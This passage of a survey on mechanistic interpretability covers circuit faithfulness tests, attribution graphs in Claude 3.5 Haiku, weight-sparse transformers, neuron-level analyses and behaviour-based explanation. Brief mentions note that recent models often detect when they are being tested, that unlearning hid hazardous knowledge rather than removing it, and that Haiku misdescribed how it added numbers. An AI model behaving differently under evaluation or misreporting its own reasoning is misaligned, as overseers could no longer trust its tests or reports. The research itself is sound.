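| Docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

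Despite their failures, both GPT-2 small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The equivalence test is also very strict in one way, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that kept 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is a problem for anyone who uses these circuits as an answer key.

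A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real flaw.

Their results also depended on the choice of ablation. In one of their looser tests, they checked whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one. When they ablated with swaps, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but this strange result disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

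### The same search on different data

Most papers report one circuit, found on one dataset with one set of options. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated such a circuit as an estimate and measured how much it varied. They used three tasks and three models: GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. They bootstrapped the original dataset, picking prompts at random with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and repeated the whole search on each. In other runs they reworded the prompts, changed the strength of the noise used to disrupt the input, or summarised the effects by their median instead of their mean.

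One way to compare two circuits is to divide the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or about 0.33.

Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Part of this variation was present before any approximation, because the exact effect of each connection differed widely between prompts on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Gradient methods, which approximate these effects, added errors, and the choice of which connections to keep could turn small differences in the estimates into large differences in the circuit. No combination of options was consistently more stable than the others.

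Different methods also give different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with integrated gradients in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while integrated-gradients circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. The integrated-gradients circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to become faithful. Integrated gradients did much better on MIB, whose scores cover many circuit sizes and measure logit differences instead of right answers.

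Different lists of connections can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also searched for circuits on separate groups of inputs, and a circuit found on one group didn't work consistently better on that group than on the others. Researchers therefore need to compare what circuits do as well as which connections they contain. Resampling is good at revealing that a result depends on the particular prompts, but it can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. If a method always picks A in the two-unit network because A comes first in the code, every run will return the same incomplete circuit.

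### Explanations as stand-in models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common way to describe all these tests. It treats an explanation as a stand-in model, simpler than the network, that people use to answer questions about the network. Researchers using any method should be able to state three things:

- the questions that the stand-in must answer, and how often each comes up
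- the forms that the stand-in may take, such as circuits or linear probes
- the measure of error between its answers and the network's

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, and it is identifiable if no other explanation has an equally low error. Familiar scores are special cases. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average error when all the questions are about swaps, the allowed forms are alignments with a given algorithm, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

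We can apply this to circuit discovery in the two-unit network. The allowed forms are the four possible circuits, with every unit outside the circuit set to 0, and the error is how often the circuit gives the wrong output. We first ask only what the network outputs on an ordinary run. We then add four questions, each weighted equally with the first, about what the network outputs if someone sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

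| Circuit | Error on ordinary runs | Error on all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary runs, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both predict the network's output equally well. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between the first two, and no impartial rule could break it because A and B are interchangeable. Setting a unit's value by hand does distinguish the circuits. If someone sets B to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still predicts x, which is wrong half the time. If someone sets A to 0, the network still outputs x through B, but this circuit predicts 0 and is again wrong half the time. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly in every case.

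The proposal also makes it easier to say which test can find which problem:

- An estimate may depend on the sample or the settings. Repeating the analysis with new ones reveals this.
- Every allowed explanation may fit badly. A large error in the best one reveals this, if the researcher reports it.
- Several explanations may fit equally well. More data of the same kind won't help, and researchers have to look for rivals or ask new questions.
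- The measurement may not be about the thing claimed. Null models catch some of these cases, such as a probe that only reads the input words.

The proposal leaves the choice of questions to researchers, who could pick ones that favour their preferred explanation, though they would at least have to disclose their choice. This choice matters most when no allowed explanation is perfect, because a different mix of questions can then change which explanation scores best. In the example, we also knew in advance to change units A and B. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will expose a backup, which may become active only in some contexts.

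### An audit of the claims

A method can pass all these tests while the paper about it claims something they don't check. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers for this problem. They compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that each method can reach with the level that the claim's wording suggests. For example, activation patching counts as evidence about interventions, but the phrase "the circuit" counts as a counterfactual claim because it suggests that there is only one circuit.

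A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight, with people defining the levels and reviewing the worked examples that guided it. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording that went beyond what the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Excusing phrases that may only be convention, such as "the circuit" for the circuit the researchers found, lowers the figure to 47%.

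Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, their agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method and 0.56 on the level of the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand, so agreement on the wording fell short. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. This spread suggests more uncertainty than the 47% to 54% that Joshi and colleagues describe as the robust range. The models may also share biases from similar training data, so even good agreement wouldn't prove their classifications right.

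The audit's results depend partly on how it classifies a few verbs. Its instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, so a probing paper that uses the word is rated as overclaiming by two levels. Yet Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, which a probe can support. The audit also coded hedged claims such as "may encode" at full strength because a hurried reader might miss the hedge. A finding can still be correct when its wording is overstated. One paper that the audit used as an example of overstatement describes an algorithm that several other groups have since confirmed.

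## How much of a large language model has been explained causally?

Most of the circuits in these tests cover one narrow task in a small model. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire have tried to explain much more, including commercial models and models with tens of billions of parameters. Their headline figures, such as 50%, 90% and 92.2%, each measure something different, and none is the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can trace from input to output. Comparing the projects requires checking what the researchers changed, on which inputs, and how much remained unexplained.

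### A readable replacement

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain a model by building a more readable copy of it. The copy keeps the original's attention layers but replaces its feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and reconstructs its output, so it can do the layer's job. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and W(k→n) holds the weights with which those features write to layer n, the reconstructed output of layer n is

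ŷ(n) = W(1→n)a(1) + W(2→n)a(2) + … + W(n→n)a(n).

The training objective resembles a sparse autoencoder's, summed over all layers. The Anthropic team trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

The best copy of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the 50% isn't an average over ordinary text. Errors build up in the copy because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

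To study one prompt, the team therefore corrects the copy by adding back the error each layer made on that prompt and freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's activations and output because the team built it to, but it can respond differently to an intervention. Suppose a unit in the original outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 8, so the team adds 2. If an intervention would change the original's output to 6 and the transcoder's to 7, the corrected copy gives 9 instead of 6.

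### From a graph to an experiment

An attribution graph shows how the corrected copy reaches one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors that the team added back, and the candidate outputs. A link's strength is the source's activation times the weight connecting it to the target. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 4 connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 connects to it with weight 1. The links have strengths 2 and 3, so they give "say Austin" a total input of 5. Links always add up like this because the team has frozen the other nonlinear steps.

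Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program keeps only the nodes and links that most affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features in the graph, as opposed to errors and removed nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

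The graph describes the copy, so the last step is to test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

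The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the representation of Texas and how much through the shortcut. To suppress features, the team set them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. These features are never negative on real inputs, so the experiment may have some of the problems of unnatural activations.

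In a second case, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing both features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the last word the model predicted, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The team found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

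### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The frozen attention patterns leave the largest gap. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. It would miss, for example, the step in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit in which four heads turn later heads' attention away from "John". The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't have revealed such a step either.

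Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs across many pairs of features. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, so the graphs are a good guide to which experiments are worth running. The corrected copy did less well as a substitute for the model. When the team made the same change in both, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew over the following layers.

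Merging repeated features across layers makes the graphs readable, but it may also cause some of the mismatch. When completing "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a copy of the model with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. If the original model does pass the signal along layer by layer, the simpler graph has the wrong causal structure, and predictions based on it about the effect of interrupting the signal halfway could be wrong.

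The interventions have another limitation. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values over a range of layers and let the model run freely only after that, so some of the effects that the graph predicts are bound to occur within the range. They acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graphs cover more inputs for addition than for any other case. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. One path handles the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum at different levels of precision, and one of their features represents a sum near 92. The two kinds of information together give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

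The model needs something like features for particular pairs of digits, even though they look wasteful. The input to a feature is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above zero, at least one of the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be too. A feature that responded to every pair adding up to 5 in one step would therefore also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. An intermediate step that detects particular pairs avoids this.

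When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and it appears in many texts in the model's training data. Explaining a sum is a separate task from doing it, and the model may not use what it learned for one task in the other.

Some of the interventions fit both accounts. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if the 6 had become a 9. Someone adding 39 and 59 by carrying would also get 98. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but replacing the 9 with a 6 would give 92, so the team warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

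Another measurement is evidence against carrying. When the last-digit features were suppressed, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column, so disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. The result is also consistent with the trouble researchers had finding a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, although that is a different model.

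The team plotted the addition features over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most of the connections between them made sense in terms of these paths. The description is broad, but the interventions they report concern 36 + 59. They don't explain what makes the model treat the prompt as a sum, or why its attention moves the digits where it does. Like Othello-GPT, Haiku seems to combine many partial rules, and almost none of its features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

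### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the need for a replacement model by training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow directly.

One task they traced was closing a Python string, which can start with a single or a double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. In the circuit, one neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current token, where the model predicts the matching mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does.

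The team isolated each circuit by removing as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on the task. Averaged over their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text. The circuits could do the tasks alone, and removing only their few parts from the full model severely damaged its performance. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing the three main Name Mover heads had little effect because other heads took over.

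For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero reduces capability. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models, and they had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They traced circuits for simple tasks that they had designed, so most of what even these small models do remains untraced.

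The dense models that people use were not trained this way. As a possible way to study them, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. If the translation is good, a researcher could find a variable in the sparse model and intervene on its counterpart in the dense one. But this method adds an alignment map, which may be wrong.

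*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its two checks, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, the dense model used for comparison. The share of nonzero weights explained is more useful than the share of all weights, because zeros need no explanation and counting them would make the result look impressive for almost any very sparse model.

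### A return to single neurons

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because single neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that this view rests on a mistake. In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata also worked on rated about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable by its most generous measure.

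The essay attributes much of the apparent disorder to how neurons develop in training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also revisits a famous circuit in an image model, which seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination.

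Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. The figure also describes neurons one at a time, so someone could know every neuron's job and still not know which neurons produced a particular answer, or how.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplements the essay with interventions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few small feed-forward networks, called experts, and one shared expert processes every token. For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router chose to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

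This is a strong result about a very large set of small activations, because the team removed them all at once, leaving fewer components that could act as backups. It doesn't explain what the remaining 7.8% do, which is still 320 neurons per layer for each token, or thousands across the network. If the loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058, which would typically lower the probability of the right token by about 6%. But the same average could result if most tokens were unaffected and a few important ones became much harder to predict.

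The team then had AI agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Like the earlier description scores, this result may not distinguish a broad description from a narrow one.

In a second, more demanding test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with the ones that a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the predicted activations would lower it by about 0.0058. So the descriptions capture much of what determines when these neurons matter, at least when they fire strongly. Singh and colleagues had done something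 similar in Othello-GPT by replacing neurons with decision trees.

### How many neurons a token needs

The 92.2% figure came from one model and excluded the shared expert. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the model Goodfire had tested, the rule kept about 18% of active neurons once the shared expert was included. Ranking all neurons together reduced this to 12%.

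In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
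| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share still rises. Anyone following the computation has to account for all of them, so by this measure larger models are harder to explain. But a share of 12% or 18% is still small, and the criticism doesn't affect the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

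Another criticism is that neurons in experts looked selective partly because the router sends each expert similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one reason for this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Neuron descriptions and average losses come from a chosen body of text. A neuron with one clear job in that text might have a different job in a rare situation, and weak activations that hardly matter on average might matter in that situation.

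The neuron results also seem to conflict with *Circuit Tracing*, where transcoder features beat neurons on every measure. That comparison ignored neurons below a fixed threshold and used automatic scores from before the 2025 improvements in tools, so the later studies may describe neurons better. *Circuit Tracing* and the later studies do agree that neurons are easier to interpret when they fire strongly. inneratom-ai also credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

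### The J-lens

A description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain what the neuron does. Each neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a vector that is the same for every input. To interpret the neuron's effect, one has to interpret w. Anthropic's researchers do this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced for activations in general.

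The lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Let h(n, t) be the residual stream at layer n and token t, and h(final, t′) the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later token. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of h(final, t′) for a tiny change in each number of h(n, t). The team averages these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

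J(n) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t).

Multiplying an activation by J(n) estimates its effect on the final vector. The model's last steps then turn this estimate into a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring ones serve as a description of the activation.

Suppose raising one number in h by 0.1 raises the score of "John" by 0.2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the others. The derivatives are 2 and 0, so their average is 1, and the lens links the number to "John". If the derivatives were 2 in half the contexts and −2 in the rest, the average would be 0, and the lens would show no link, although the number affects the score of "John" in every context.

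The lens therefore summarises the effects of many tiny changes made on other prompts. Reading it on a new prompt doesn't show what the activation does there, so researchers still have to intervene on that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues did so by swapping the parts of an activation that lie along two words' directions, and by suppressing such directions altogether. When they suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So some tasks depend on these directions, but much of the model's processing doesn't.

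They describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although they have extensions for longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. There are also more word directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as many different sums of these directions. They choose a sum with few terms, but call the limit on terms somewhat arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders are underspecified in the same way.

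Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy derivatives from some token positions also corrupt the simple average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

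### What neurons contribute

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the J-lens to the outputs of neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name they share. But the neuron's output has the same effect in both cases, which is to add "John".

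They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This count depends on the lens, which could miss a second concept that doesn't correspond to a single word or whose effects cancel out across contexts.

They also tested their hypotheses by intervening. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers to see whether the same vector means the same thing in different parts of the network, and found that its meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This supports describing w once instead of separately for each layer, but the result doesn't cover every layer, and "roughly the same" is weaker than an exact match in effects.

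When researchers switched off neurons to study facts, they usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can tell what each one contributes. But no single neuron carries the fact, and switching one off will often change nothing.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons for practical tasks in open models. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The study also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared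 to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and the neurons helped to show how.

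## Can a useful explanation do without a causal model?

Shone and Dunlap could use a model's neurons to detect harmful text and steer the model without tracing how it reached any particular answer. People also explain language models without looking inside them, by pointing to their training data, their size or what they seem to believe. Most of these explanations are causal, but the causes they describe are often the training or the prompt rather than the activations.

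### Explanations from training and scale

McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that knowing a language model was trained to predict the next word of internet text is enough to predict where it will fail. Such a model should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

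Bayes's rule may explain this. Suppose the letters favour an unusual sentence over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common sentence occurs 100 times as often in text. A predictor that combines these ratios will give the common sentence 10 times the probability of the unusual one.

This explanation is causal even though it doesn't mention activations. It implies that GPT-4 would have been better at a rare version of the cipher if the internet had contained more examples of it. Training models on altered text could test this. McCoy and colleagues instead compared finished models' performance on different tasks, which is weaker evidence about the effect of training. Their explanation also predicts which kinds of message GPT-4 will have trouble with, but it doesn't show what went wrong in any particular message.

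Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling the text would lower this to 1.91, and doubling the parameters would lower it to 1.92. (Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got different constants, so the exact figures are uncertain.) These are answers to what-if questions in Woodward's sense, and they rest on experiments, because the team chose N and D. But they concern changes to training, and nobody could use them to work out what happens when an attention head is removed.

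The constant 1.69 offers a different kind of explanation. It estimates how unpredictable the text itself is, and so how much loss would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If the estimate is right, it is mathematically impossible for any network to do better on average. A linear probe's inability to read parity has the same kind of explanation. These explanations are non-causal. They describe limits on what any network or probe can do, but many mechanisms are possible within those limits.

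### Beliefs and tacit knowledge

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. On his view, attributing a belief to the program is justified if doing so picks out a real pattern in its behaviour, even if no particular part of the program corresponds to that belief.

Other philosophers mean something more specific by knowledge. In 1981 Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, and another has learned the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand all 100 sentences. But if the second speaker forgot what one name meant, they would no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing it, because their understanding of all ten depends on a single state. Evans took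 tacit knowledge of a word to be a state like this, a common cause of understanding the sentences that contain the word. The two speakers differ much as the two parity programs do, so attributing tacit knowledge to a speaker makes a causal claim about what is inside them, although it doesn't say where the state is. Céline Budding has argued that language models can have tacit knowledge under a later version of this account by Martin Davies.

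Researchers who look for beliefs in activations also make causal claims. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses four conditions from earlier work for counting internal states as beliefs: they should mostly be true, be consistent with one another, occur across many topics, and guide what the model does. Probes have trouble with the first three and can't establish the fourth. One probe for true statements, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, and interventions could change whether a model treated a statement as true.

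Friedman and Duede think that even good probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can change with the practical stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence. A probe for "treated as true" would probably respond to both. To tell them apart, researchers would vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see when the model changes its answer. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many realistic contexts and supplement it with internal evidence.

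This proposal requires experiments on the prompt but no causal model of the network. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, though recent models often detect when they are being tested.

### Forecasting from attention patterns

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses models' attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict how each model will treat unfamiliar ones. It does not require the patterns to cause the behaviour.

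Their main task was to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Equal count:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nested:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Both rules label "(())" true and "(()" false, and they gave matching labels to all one million training strings. Their labels differ for "())(", which has two parentheses of each kind but closes a second one before opening a second. The team set aside 1,000 such strings as a test.

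They trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They trained 15 versions of each of these 18 combinations, varying the random starting weights or the order of training examples. Every model got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the test strings, most models clearly followed either equal count or the nested rule. A few one-layer models without weight decay judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so those models must have done something else on familiar strings.

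To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its heads distributed their attention at the end of a familiar string. They called position j a violation if c(j) was greater than o(j). They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention completely separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that had both. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nested rule on the test strings. This association held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, and the attention patterns improved on predictions from the training settings alone. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nested rule.

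A second experiment used 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, they learned to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These rules give different results for "My unicorn that does wait will move the dogs", where the first auxiliary is "does" but the main one is "will". Some models had a head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. These models tended to move the correct auxiliary in the unfamiliar sentences.

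The team then tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the nested behaviour, by forcing every head in the parentheses models to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, and in models that had them, this ablation lowered performance on the nested rule, as one would expect. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the string ends with more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attend to the other positions. In models with these heads, the same ablation improved performance on the nested rule. The heads had therefore made the models worse at following the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. The team found the same pattern when they ablated heads one at a time or replaced their attention with an average. In the models that formed questions, ablating the predictive heads made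 almost no difference.

Sign-matching heads may resemble the falling barometer. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are by-products of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The ablation result is still a correct causal finding. It would mislead only someone who concluded that models with sign-matching heads are unlikely to follow the nested rule.

Another result is a bigger problem for causal methods. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the test strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. An experimenter who ablated these heads only on familiar strings would have learned little about their role on the test strings.

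The team making the forecasts had advantages that are rarely available with commercial models. They knew both candidate rules, so they knew which attention patterns to look for, and they could check the association across hundreds of models. Someone studying one large model can't make that check, and single attention heads tend to matter less in larger networks. Li and colleagues also cite the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables with a causal role predicted errors on new inputs better than variables without one.

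### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It then recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

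Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Progress on ambitious work had been disappointing. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. More capable models had also made it possible to study safety problems directly.

The team was also influenced by its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first it tried to lower the reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be. It learned more once it used the autoencoders for specific tasks. It had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on new kinds of data, but this mostly proved false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the autoencoders were good for finding unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simple probes and steering vectors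 when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

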